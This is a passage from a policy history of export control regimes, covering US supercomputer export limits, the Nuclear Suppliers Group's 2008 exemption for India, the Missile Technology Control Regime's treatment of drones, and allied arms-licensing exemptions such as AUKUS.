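The 1999 revision raised the separate military limit for Tier 3 to 6,500 MTOPS, and in August 2000 a single limit for all buyers replaced it. In August 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration (1999), the Commerce Department office then in charge of dual-use licences, also moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland into Tier 1. In January 2001 it merged all of Tier 2 into Tier 1, so an exemption that had begun with 28 countries now covered well over 100.

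In 1995 a computer of 4,500 MTOPS, like those at Chelyabinsk-70, was at three times the supercomputer threshold, and an American company needed a licence to sell one to a university in Germany, South Korea or China. From January 1996 it could sell to all three without a licence, provided the Chinese university was a civilian user. Sales to the Chinese military still needed a licence until the limit of 6,500 MTOPS took effect. Even then, the US government could block the sale of any computer to a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme. By 2004 most new desktop computers were faster than the 4,500 MTOPS machine, running at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

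By then MTOPS had become a poor measure of a computer's performance, because it depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the computer retrieved data from memory or moved it between processors. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, which is based on how many trillion additions and multiplications a computer can perform on high-precision numbers each second. As of January 2006, the United States had not yet added it to its regulations.

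### Could anyone still control computers?

Goodman and colleagues made the official case for relaxing the controls. They argued that a workable threshold had to be above the speed of computers that companies made in large numbers, sold through many dealers and let customers upgrade, because governments could no longer track those computers and so could not enforce controls on them. It also had to be below the speed at which important military uses began, so that computers capable of those uses stayed controlled.

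In mid-1995 they put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found one group of military uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000, so the range of workable thresholds was already narrowing.

GAO thought that the government had relied too heavily on this study. GAO found no data behind the claim that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were becoming uncontrollable, and no assessment of what China or Russia could do with them. Its own survey suggested that foreign competition was limited. Of the three Japanese companies that competed with American firms worldwide, two reported no sales to Tier 3 countries and the third supplied figures that GAO could not use. One German company had made several sales to Tier 3 countries. Japan, Germany and Britain all had controls similar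 to the American ones. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated test in a global market.

The two sides also disagreed about India. Cray, the leading American supercomputer maker, applied in 1990 to sell India a machine, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after a long review. By then India had built its own supercomputer and was marketing it in competition with Cray. Business groups called this a needless loss. Supporters of controls answered that the delay had slowed India's nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have built its own machine if it could have bought an equivalent abroad, as Johnston recounts.

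Clustering, or linking ordinary computers to work on one problem, weakened the case for controls more than foreign competition did. By 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, while the Tier 3 limit in late 2000 was 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled single machines. Scientists at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States said that China and India had the expertise to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single supercomputer. Controls could therefore still make a weapons laboratory's work slower and harder, even if they could no longer deny it computing power.

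### Why the controls loosened

The increase in the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 is the strongest evidence that Washington relaxed the controls by choice. The government justified it by predicting that ten companies would sell computers of about that speed early in the year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, the American company Unisys, was making them by May. According to the Defense Department, Japan had sold no computers above the old limit to China, Russia or India in 2001. Foreign rivals were not yet forcing the change, although American computer companies had warned that they soon would.

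Advances in technology still meant the limits had to rise eventually, but the government chose how far and how early to raise them. If it had kept the 1991 threshold, it would have been requiring export licenses for personal computers by 1998, because one with a Pentium II chip could reach 408 MTOPS. Officials generally set new limits just above the speed they expected mass-market machines to reach within months.

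There is much less evidence that the system fragmented through undercutting. In the disputes of 1993 and 1995, the larger supplier, the United States, pushed for looser controls while Japan resisted. Japan's reluctance may have kept the threshold at 1,500 MTOPS for two years, but it did not stop Washington from introducing the tiers. The bilateral arrangement thus gave Japan some influence over American policy but no veto.

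Control lists diverged in 2002, when the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other Wassenaar members were still at 28,000. GAO noted that this gave American exporters an advantage over firms that still needed licences. The Commerce Department said it had consulted its Wassenaar partners, but it had not obtained their consensus. State Department officials feared that this would make agreement on other items harder, but the members still agreed on the new measure of computer performance three years later.

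## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the exemption for India, 1974–2026

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. In 2008 the group exempted India from its most important condition of sale. Critics made several specific predictions about what would follow, most of which can now be checked.

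### A condition that took 17 years to agree

Safeguards are the inspections and record-keeping by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor without safeguards, partly because the two governments agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliged its members to require safeguards on their nuclear exports, but neither India nor France, a major supplier, had joined. India has nuclear weapons but is not one of the five countries that count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty.

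Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. In 1978 they published guidelines with a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment that they would export only under safeguards. They could not agree on how much the safeguards should cover. If inspectors checked only the exported items and whatever the buyer made with them, the buyer could run an inspected foreign reactor alongside an uninspected weapons plant. Full-scope safeguards would close this gap by covering all the buyer's nuclear activities, present and future.

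Stewart (2025) uses British archives in *Finally a functional regime* to trace the failure to agree on full-scope safeguards back to France. French officials did not want to discriminate against countries outside the NPT or create a nuclear version of CoCom. In September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven governments supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would accept them if France did. France refused, and the group stopped meeting after September 1977.

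By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, ordinary industrial devices that can also power the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Because there was no common forum, British officials had to approach other supplier governments one at a time. According to Stewart, governments were slow to adopt dual-use controls in those years, and the controls varied widely.

The group met again in March 1991, mainly because of Iraq's secret weapons programme. By then France had dropped its objection, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. In April 1992 the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Most already had some version of this rule in national policy. With France in the treaty, the rule would not disrupt trade among members, and it mainly affected outsiders such as India and Pakistan.

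### Two exceptions and the fuel for Tarapur

The members attached two exceptions to the new condition. The guidelines in force before the India decision, which appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007), define them as follows:

- **Safety.** In exceptional cases, a member could supply a country without full-scope safeguards if the export was essential to the safe operation of an existing facility and that facility was itself under safeguards. The supplier had to inform the other members and, if appropriate, consult them.
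- **Earlier contracts.** The condition did not apply to agreements made on or before 3 April 1992. For a country that adopted the guidelines later, the cut-off was the date on which it did so.

Neither exception required the consent of the other members, so each supplier judged its own case. Russia used both to supply India.

Russia relied on the exception for earlier contracts to sell India two power reactors, arguing that a 1988 agreement covered them. The United States asked for proof that the agreement had included a commercial contract for those reactors. Russia provided none and went ahead with the sale, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017).

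In February 2001 Russia used the safety exception to ship fuel to Tarapur, a power station in western India with two American-built reactors. The United States had stopped supplying its fuel in 1980. According to Frontline, France supplied it from 1983 to 1993, and China reportedly sent 30 tonnes in 1994–95. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* reports that the State Department called the Russian shipment a violation and said that the "overwhelming majority" of members had expressed strong concerns two months before it. Tarapur was under safeguards, so Russia met that part of the test. Its claim that the fuel was essential for safety was weaker, because operators can shut down a reactor that is running out of fuel.

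In response to the objections, Russia announced in December 2004 that it would not refuel Tarapur again. In July 2005, President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced plans for full civil nuclear cooperation, and Bush promised to seek a change in the group's rules. Russia reversed its decision after that announcement, according to the Arms Control Association (2006).

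In March 2006 Russia notified the group that it would supply Tarapur under the safety exception. In a briefing published by the Indian Embassy, an Indian spokesman argued that a fuel shortage would have affected the plant's "reliable and safe" operation. The United States expressed reservations, but Hibbs found little opposition from other members this time.

The rule and the reactors were the same as in 2001. The main difference was that the United States, which had led the earlier protests, now wanted an exemption for India. Its proposal probably weakened the rule more than two years before the group adopted the exemption, but Russia had already stretched both exceptions while Washington was still defending the rule.

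### From a bilateral deal to a group decision

American companies could not sell India reactors until the two governments had a nuclear cooperation agreement in force, which depended on the group lifting the full-scope condition. Washington at first considered asking for an exemption based on criteria that India would have to meet. According to Hibbs, the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell India nuclear equipment, instead insisted on a unique exception without criteria. Pakistan, which could have tried to meet such criteria, could not use an exemption that named only India.

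By mid-2006 Britain also supported the proposal, while Sweden and Ireland were strongly critical. Most other members were undecided, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Still Split on U.S.-Indian Deal*. They wanted to see what the US Congress would do and what safeguards India would accept. The Arms Control Association also listed China, Austria, New Zealand and Norway among the opponents.

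On 1 August 2008 the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for India's civilian facilities. The United States then gave the group a draft decision. Unlike earlier versions, the draft did not make supply depend on India keeping its promises, according to *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Squassoni, 2008). Members proposed more than 50 amendments at a two-day meeting in August, which ended without agreement.

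The group's members met again on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated the country's commitments, and on 6 September the members adopted the exemption by consensus. Squassoni's *Missed Opportunity* (2008) attributes the outcome to American diplomatic pressure and counts only about a dozen superficial changes to the draft.

The final text, in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), takes note of several steps by India. India had promised to:

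- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards;
- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for the civilian facilities;
- refrain from transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it;
- adopt effective export controls and follow the group's lists and guidelines; and
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons.

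In return, members could sell India items on the trigger list and nuclear-related dual-use goods, under these terms:

| | Other non-nuclear-weapon states | India from September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities that must be under safeguards | All | Those India declared civilian |
| Permitted use of imports | Peaceful | Peaceful, and only in safeguarded civilian facilities |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Suppliers exercise restraint | The same |
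| Response to a nuclear test | Suppliers consult and may agree to end supplies | The same |
| Reports to the group on approved sales of trigger-list items | No general duty | At every annual plenary |

India could therefore keep making weapons in uninspected facilities while importing reactors and fuel for inspected ones. India's promises were the stated basis for the exemption, but breaking them would not automatically end the exemption. A nuclear test would lead to consultations, and each government could also stop its own sales.

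### The arguments in 2008

American officials argued that the exemption would bring India into the "nonproliferation mainstream" because India would accept more inspections and control its own exports, which the embargo had not achieved. The full-scope condition had not persuaded India to give up its weapons either, since India tested again in 1998. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) called the decision a recognition of India's "impeccable" record on non-proliferation and said that nuclear energy would support sustainable growth.

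Supporters also had commercial and strategic motives. India projected a tenfold increase in nuclear power by 2020. Hibbs calls this projection unfounded, but it attracted foreign reactor makers. From 2006, some American strategists openly acknowledged that the deal was meant to offset China's growing power.

Squassoni, a former State Department official, accepted some trade with India but wanted four conditions: an end to supplies if India tested a nuclear device, a ban on enrichment and reprocessing technology, a link between supplies and India's 2005 commitments, and a declaration that India had stopped producing material for weapons. She objected to technology transfers because inspectors can monitor a plant but cannot stop engineers from using what they learn there in a military plant.

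Other critics worried more about the effect on other countries. Non-nuclear-weapon states had given up nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear trade, and India would now get that trade while keeping its weapons. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Updated on U.S.-Indian Deal* reported that some suppliers feared this would lead others to reconsider their own restraint. The Arms Control Association warned that China might seek similar exemptions for Pakistan, and Pacific Forum's *NSG Waiver for India* reported a wider fear that other countries would ask for waivers too.

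Supporters and opponents of the exemption mostly valued the full-scope condition for different reasons. If the condition was meant to change India's behaviour, it had failed, and India's new promises were a gain. But exempting a country that had conducted six nuclear tests could do harm even if India kept every promise, if the purpose was to show every other country that building the bomb would limit its access to nuclear trade.

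### Pakistan and the Chashma reactors

China came closest to doing what the critics had predicted. It had sold Pakistan two power reactors at Chashma before it joined the group in 2004. When it joined, it told the other members it would keep supplying fuel for those two but did not mention plans for more. In 2010 it disclosed that it would build Chashma-3 and Chashma-4.

China did not ask for a waiver but claimed that a pre-2004 nuclear pact with Pakistan covered the new reactors, much as Russia had relied on its 1988 agreement with India. The United States has contested this claim since 2010. China produced no earlier commercial contract, according to Hibbs, and its silence in 2004 also weakens its claim. By 2017 the members were no longer actively pursuing the matter at their meetings, and China was building reactors at Karachi as well.

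China had planned to sell Pakistan more reactors before the 2008 exemption. In 2006 Pakistani officials said that China intended to export them but would not announce the sales until India and the United States had approved their own agreement, which is roughly what happened. The exemption therefore seems to have affected when China announced the sales, and perhaps how hard others resisted, more than whether China wanted to make them. The 2006 account does not show whether the plan predated the Bush–Singh announcement of 2005, and it does not support China's legal claim, which depended on an agreement made before China joined the group in 2004.

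China had its own reasons to sell to Pakistan. Its state nuclear company wanted a record as an exporter, and Pakistan offered strategic benefits such as access to ports on the Arabian Sea. The contract exception also gave China a way to proceed without relying on the India decision. Still, the United States was in a weaker position to insist on full-scope safeguards for Pakistan after persuading the group to drop them for India.

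No other country has obtained a waiver like India's. The group's official history, updated in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), mentions only India's. Pakistan sought equal treatment from 2005, and China called for "non-discrimination", but any member could block a waiver because the group decides by consensus. The prediction of more waivers was wrong about the group's formal decisions, although Pakistan got reactors without a waiver.

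It is harder to test the fear that countries without nuclear weapons would reconsider their decision not to build them. That decision depends on a country's enemies and alliances as well as its access to nuclear trade, so even a new weapons programme would not show that the Indian exemption had caused it.

### Many suppliers, different terms

Squassoni also predicted that India would exploit differences between its suppliers. The exemption made this possible because it set only minimum terms. According to Arms Control Today, Russia's agreements with India did not specify any circumstances, including a nuclear test, in which Russia would suspend fuel supplies. A Russian diplomat said only that Moscow would follow the group's rules.

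The Hyde Act, which Congress passed in 2006, set conditions on American nuclear trade with India that the group's exemption did not contain. Howard Berman, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, found it "incomprehensible" that the administration would seek an exemption with few or none of those conditions. The administration had thus obtained looser rules for foreign competitors than for American companies. Congress still approved the bilateral agreement later in 2008.

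Other governments followed. South Korea signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2011, and Japan signed one in 2016. By 2017 the American company Westinghouse had negotiated the outline of a deal for six reactors, and the French company EDF had agreed to build another six.

The exemption removed the group's bar on sales to India, but each government still decided for itself whether to sell, and some uranium exporters moved slowly. Dutta (2026) reports in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* that Australia agreed only in July 2026, after 12 years, and attributes exporters' caution to India's position outside the NPT.

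Suppliers therefore did offer India different terms, as Squassoni expected. This divided the group less than the Tarapur dispute had, because all the members had agreed that India could buy. The exemption ended the conflict over Russian fuel by permitting the trade that had caused it, but the group could no longer use that trade to press India to accept inspection of its remaining facilities.

### Stricter rules for enrichment and reprocessing

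Enrichment and reprocessing can produce the material for a bomb, and in 2008 the group's guidelines called only for suppliers to "exercise restraint" in exporting the technology. Members had been discussing stricter criteria since 2004. Squassoni doubted that members could adopt these criteria after exempting India, especially because the exemption provided for consultations with India on changes to the guidelines.

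The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted new rules on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology in June 2011. Horner's *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports* describes the main change as a requirement that buyers belong to the NPT and comply with it fully, which excluded India. The members did not have to amend India's 2008 exemption, because it kept sensitive exports subject to the guideline paragraphs they rewrote. India had a right to be consulted but no veto.

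Many Indians had understood the 2008 decision as a "clean waiver" that lifted all previous restrictions. American officials pointed out that it covered only the full-scope safeguards condition, and that members had agreed in 2004, before the US–India deal, that NPT membership should be a criterion.

The new rules also contained compromises. Argentina and Brazil could qualify under their joint inspection system without signing an Additional Protocol, which critics considered a serious flaw. The group also dropped a proposed list of subjective tests, such as whether a buyer had a credible reason to want the technology, and instead let suppliers consider relevant factors "at their national discretion". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), one country had withheld its agreement until the list was removed. Carnegie expected the change to make no practical difference because suppliers could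 still consider the same factors.

Less than three years after exempting India, however, the group had tightened a rule that applied to the country. The rule has lasted, and in 2024 members endorsed a review that recommended no change to the special arrangements for enrichment technology, according to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026).

### India in three regimes but not the fourth

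In November 2010 President Barack Obama endorsed India's entry into all four export control regimes. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, as Parekh (2026) notes in *India’s Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, and the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group over the next two years. It has not managed to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Membership would give India a say in decisions, including whether to admit Pakistan. The main formal obstacle was that India, unlike every existing member, did not belong to the NPT. In May 2011 the United States circulated a confidential paper with two ways around this. The group could rewrite its admission criteria to fit India, or recognise that the criteria were only factors to consider and a candidate need not meet them all.

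India applied to join in 2016, and the Obama administration pressed other governments to admit it before Obama left office. At the plenary in Seoul that June, members decided only to keep discussing the participation of countries outside the NPT, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). Hibbs suggests that by the end of the year Washington may have worn down the resistance of nearly every opponent except China.

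China's position had hardened. By 2015 it was linking India's admission to the United States' refusal to let China join the Missile Technology Control Regime. Later it required India to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its nuclear weapons. Some participants and Indian diplomats attributed China's position to rivalry with India, including over India's bid for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

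Pakistan has also applied to join the group. Members feared that India, once admitted, would use its own veto to keep Pakistan out. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, secured India's agreement in principle not to block Pakistan. But because Pakistan is also outside the NPT, China's insistence that members belong to the treaty led many governments to conclude that China was not serious about admitting Pakistan either.

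India's application was still pending in February 2026, according to the EurAsian Times (2026). Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to India's bid in June 2026 (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*), but such statements have little effect while one member objects.

China does not belong to any of the three regimes that admitted India, so it could not block India there. That probably explains much of why those regimes admitted India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not, although the NPT also matters more in a nuclear regime than in the other three. In 2008 the United States overcame the doubts of smaller countries and China went along with the exemption, but in 2016 the United States could not overcome China's opposition.

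### How much common control survived

The group's members kept a common control list throughout. They agreed on 54 amendments in a review that ended in 2013 and adopted further changes after their plenaries in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In those three years, the Wassenaar Arrangement could not agree on several major proposals. According to the group's history, members have reported and consulted on sales to India at every regular meeting since 2008. No rival body has taken over the group's decisions, and India and Pakistan have tried to join the group rather than build an alternative.

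Undercutting began before the exemption. Russia supplied Tarapur in 2001 against the objections of most members. After 2008, the dispute was over China's trade with Pakistan. This trade came close to a rival exemption, because China justified it with a claim that the United States rejected. Both disputes concerned buyers with close ties to powerful suppliers. According to Hibbs, officials in member governments were still broadly confident in 2017 that no supplier would knowingly approve trigger-list exports to a country seeking nuclear weapons.

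The Indian exemption did most harm to the enforcement of the full-scope condition. Russia suspended its supplies to Tarapur under pressure while Washington defended the condition, then resumed them with little opposition once Washington sought an exemption for India. The group later stopped pursuing China's claim. The exceptions for safety and earlier contracts also weakened enforcement by letting a supplier act on its own interpretation without proving its case to the others. Without the 2008 exemption, China could still have used the contract exception to sell reactors to Pakistan, but it would probably have met more resistance.

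## Missile technology and defence trade between close allies, 1979–2026

The Nuclear Suppliers Group set a fixed condition and then exempted India from it. The main rule of the Missile Technology Control Regime is looser, because partners are only presumed to refuse sales of the largest missiles and drones. A government can approve a sale by deciding that it overcomes this presumption, and since 2020 the United States has decided this in advance for whole classes of drones. Separately, the United States has exempted its closest allies from much of its arms licensing in return for their tightening their own controls.

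### The presumption of denial

The Missile Technology Control Regime divides its control list into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, their major subsystems (such as rocket stages and guidance sets), and the factories that make them. Partners apply a "strong presumption" against exporting any of these. They may approve such sales only on rare occasions, and only with binding assurances from the buyer's government (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, 2022). Category II covers less capable missiles and drones and a long list of dual-use equipment, which partners can license more freely.

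The Missile Technology Control Regime's only absolute ban is on exporting factories for Category I systems. Each partner decides on all other exports itself, so it can make an exception without the others' consent. Because no treaty comparable to the NPT backs the regime, the main evidence of a norm against selling large missiles is the partners' own restraint.

### South Korea's missile limits

In 1979, eight years before the regime existed, South Korea wanted American technology to develop its own missiles. According to Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021), it accepted limits on their range and payload in return. The two governments later relaxed these limits in stages:

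| Year | Maximum range of ballistic missiles | Maximum payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg |
| 2017 | 800 km | None |
| 2021 | None | None |

The 2001 revision helped South Korea join the regime. The presumption of denial applies only to exports, but the United States also wanted new members to forgo Category I missiles of their own. The Arms Control Association's *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership* (2001) explains that a candidate had to satisfy Washington because admission required consensus. The new limit matched the Category I threshold and put most targets in North Korea within range.

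The later revisions went far beyond that threshold. In 2012 the two governments also raised the payload limit for South Korean drones from 500 to 2,500 kilograms and removed the limit on their range. A revision in 2020 eased the rules on space rockets, and in May 2021 Presidents Joe Biden and Moon Jae-in ended the guidelines altogether. The main reason for these changes was North Korea's weapons programmes. The 2017 revision, for example, followed its sixth nuclear test. Washington relaxed the limits because its ally was in more danger, whereas exceptions in CoCom had multiplied when members felt less threatened.

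American officials explained the changes to the other partners and said that they had no implications for other countries' missile exports. That position was easy to defend, because South Korea was mostly gaining freedom to build missiles, not to sell them. The 2021 decision to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles was harder to reconcile with the presumption of denial, because the United States was exporting a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for more than 1,000 kilometres. China criticised the Tomahawk decision, but Brockmann and colleagues found no partner that had publicly questioned either it or the South Korean changes. The regime's meetings are confidential, so partners may have objected in private.

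### Treating large drones differently

A large surveillance drone such as the American Global Hawk exceeds the Category I threshold, so the regime applies the same presumption of denial to it as to a ballistic missile. In March 2018 the United States proposed treating most drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The proposal excluded cruise missiles. American officials revised it repeatedly and discussed it at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, but it stalled, mainly because of Russian opposition.

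On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the change as national policy. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, defended it on two grounds in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). The first was legal. Ford compared the presumption of denial to the presumption of innocence, which a court can overturn on the evidence. He argued that partners had come to treat the presumption of denial as a prohibition, although the guidelines had always allowed exceptions.

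Ford's second argument was that the presumption of denial stopped partners, but not China or Iran, from selling slow drones that posed little risk of delivering a nuclear weapon. Buyers still got drones, but from the suppliers that cared least about proliferation.

The legal argument is persuasive for individual sales but less so for a whole class of drones, because Category I exports are supposed to be rare under the guidelines. Ford answered that officials would still examine each sale and could refuse it.

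Critics worried most about what other suppliers would do. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said the decision would let others ignore international restraints (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). Senator Bob Menendez warned that more deadly weapons would reach human rights abusers. The likely buyers included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Washington had previously refused both countries, and both had carried out air strikes that killed civilians in Yemen.

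Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reported that close allies had also asked Washington not to act alone. Ford, however, wrote that many partners supported the American proposal. Both accounts could be true, since a government could want the regime to change its rule and still object to one member changing it alone.

The claim about Chinese competition was partly right. China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines but is not a partner. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that press and expert reports identify China as an exporter of Category I drones. Stohl doubted that the policy would win back customers, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones to which the presumption did not apply.

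Later events give some support to Stohl's doubts. President Biden kept the 2020 policy, yet in 2025 the UAE and some Eastern European countries were still struggling to buy the best American drones, according to Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact* (2025). Evidently the missile regime had not been the only obstacle, and Washington had other reasons to refuse, including the buyer's conduct in war and the risk of losing sensitive technology.

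### From slow drones to missiles and space rockets

In February 2018, the former State Department official Vann Van Diepen warned that easier rules for drones could become a precedent for conventionally armed missiles. The regime has not taken that step, but American policy has moved towards it. In January 2025, Biden signed a memorandum that allowed more flexibility on some Category I missiles, drones and space rockets for "certain partners with strong export control systems". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) linked this to defence cooperation with Australia and Britain. The memorandum kept the ban on exporting complete factories and a general policy against helping countries outside the regime to acquire Category I military missiles.

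In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Van Diepen objected most strongly to the new treatment of space rockets. The same technology can launch a satellite or a warhead, which is why Western governments had opposed space programmes in Iran and North Korea. Van Diepen argued that if the United States now helped its friends' space programmes, other suppliers could claim the same discretion to help theirs.

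On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further on drones, announcing that it would review their export much as it reviews the export of fighter aircraft. An American official told Reuters that the United States aimed to lead the drone market and stop leaving it to Türkiye and China. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that the new policy opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, argued that even this was too modest and that the United States should deliberately spread more capable missiles and drones to its friends.

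The Commerce Department, which licenses civilian and dual-use drones, relaxed its own rules twice in 2026. The first change let exporters send more drones to friendly countries without a licence but excluded any that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Updates Export Controls for Certain UAVs*.

### What other suppliers did

Türkiye is the clearest example of another partner exporting large drones after 2020. Its Akinci drone can carry well over 500 kilograms and entered Turkish service in August 2021. By October 2026 its customers included Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Mali and Pakistan, none of which belongs to the regime. Saudi Arabia had ordered 99 but had not received any, according to Shephard Media.

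These sales look like what the critics had predicted, but the American decision probably did not cause them. Türkiye was already flying the Akinci in 2019 and had its own commercial reasons to export it. The decision did make it harder for Washington to object, because Washington had declared that similar drones no longer deserved the presumption of denial.

The Saudi order may also test the regime's one absolute ban. Saudi Arabia's state arms company said up to 70 per cent of the drones would be produced locally (Binnie 2023). Local assembly need not involve the transfer of a complete factory, but the larger the local share, the closer the project comes to such a transfer.

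The Saudi orders also weaken the American argument that relaxing export controls would keep competitors out. Saudi Arabia asked for MQ-9s less than two years after ordering the Akinci, so it may end up with both.

The partners still share a control list, and the regimes continued to make small updates to their lists in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. The partners have diverged much more in how they treat large drones than in what they list. Russia vetoed a change to the written rule, but the United States applied the existing rule differently anyway.

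### Canada's exemption from arms licensing

Washington has also given some allies a different kind of exemption, which depends on how well they control their own exports. Like the section 5(k) agreements of the CoCom period, these exemptions reward governments for adopting stricter controls. They mainly concern the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting weapons and military technology.

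Canada has long been able to receive many unclassified American military goods without a licence, because the two countries' defence industries are closely integrated. In April 1999 the State Department sharply narrowed this exemption after finding that some buyers had used Canada to obtain American military technology for other countries.

Canada responded by changing its law. It required companies that handled controlled military goods to register with the government and screen the people with access to them, and it tightened its controls on re-exporting American goods. The United States restored much of the exemption in 2001. The threat of losing licence-free trade worked better on Canada than the threat of losing aid had on CoCom members, probably because Canadian companies depended on the trade every day and Washington had actually withdrawn the benefit.

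### AUKUS and comparable controls

Treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 gave Australia and the United Kingdom a narrower exemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation*, the treaties covered certain commercial arms sales among approved companies and government bodies but might not have covered all the work planned under AUKUS, the security partnership the two countries formed with the United States in 2021.

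In December 2023 Congress provided for a broader exemption for Australia and Britain if the administration certified that each had export controls comparable to the American ones and offered a similar exemption in return. Australia made it an offence to supply controlled technology to most foreigners inside Australia without a permit, or to pass on certain goods and technology after they had left the country, but it exempted supplies to Britain and the United States. Britain's National Security Act 2023 had already created offences for disclosing protected information, and Britain issued a general licence for trade with Australia and the United States.

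The American changes came in two parts. In April 2024 the Commerce Department removed most licence requirements for dual-use exports to both countries. In August the State Department approved the exemption for arms, which took effect in September. A company can use the arms exemption if:

- the sender and receiver are both approved, either as registered American companies or as "authorised users" in Australia or Britain;
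- the goods stay within the three countries' approved community;
- the item is not on the Excluded Technology List; and
- the value is below the level at which the administration must notify Congress.

An authorised Australian company can pass an eligible American radar part to an authorised British company without the US government's permission, but it still needs that permission to send the same part to Japan.

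Exclusions have caused most of the complaints. The researcher Tom Corben called the list of exclusions "an exemption from the exemption" and said it captured many of the technologies most relevant to AUKUS, although the reforms had sped up some exports that had taken months to license (Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS nations should exempt more tech from trade controls, researcher says* (2025)). Some exclusions are hard to remove because they reflect international arms control commitments. In July 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American research institute, was still urging Congress to shorten the list.

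More than 700 Australian and British organisations had become authorised users by the time Hogan Lovells published *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*. That figure shows how many organisations can use the exemption, not how much they trade under it, and the exemption does not cover the main channel for defence trade between the United States and Australia. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of that trade went through sales by the American government, and the department said in January 2026 that it was not changing that process for Australia or Britain.

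The three governments have continued to expand the arrangement. In December 2025 the State Department added an exemption for certain transfers that support their armed forces. In February 2026 American and Australian officials agreed to use the available exemptions as much as possible, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026).

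Washington can still suspend Australia's exemption, a risk Canada discovered in 1999. The United States Studies Centre's *Assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* also warns that copying features of the American rules could discourage innovation in Australia's defence industry.

### A European limit on vetoes over components

European governments had a similar problem with one another, because any country that helps build a weapon can block its export by refusing to license its own parts. Germany stopped most arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018, which held up British and French sales of weapons with German components. France and Germany agreed in 2019 to limit such vetoes, and Spain and the United Kingdom later joined the agreement.

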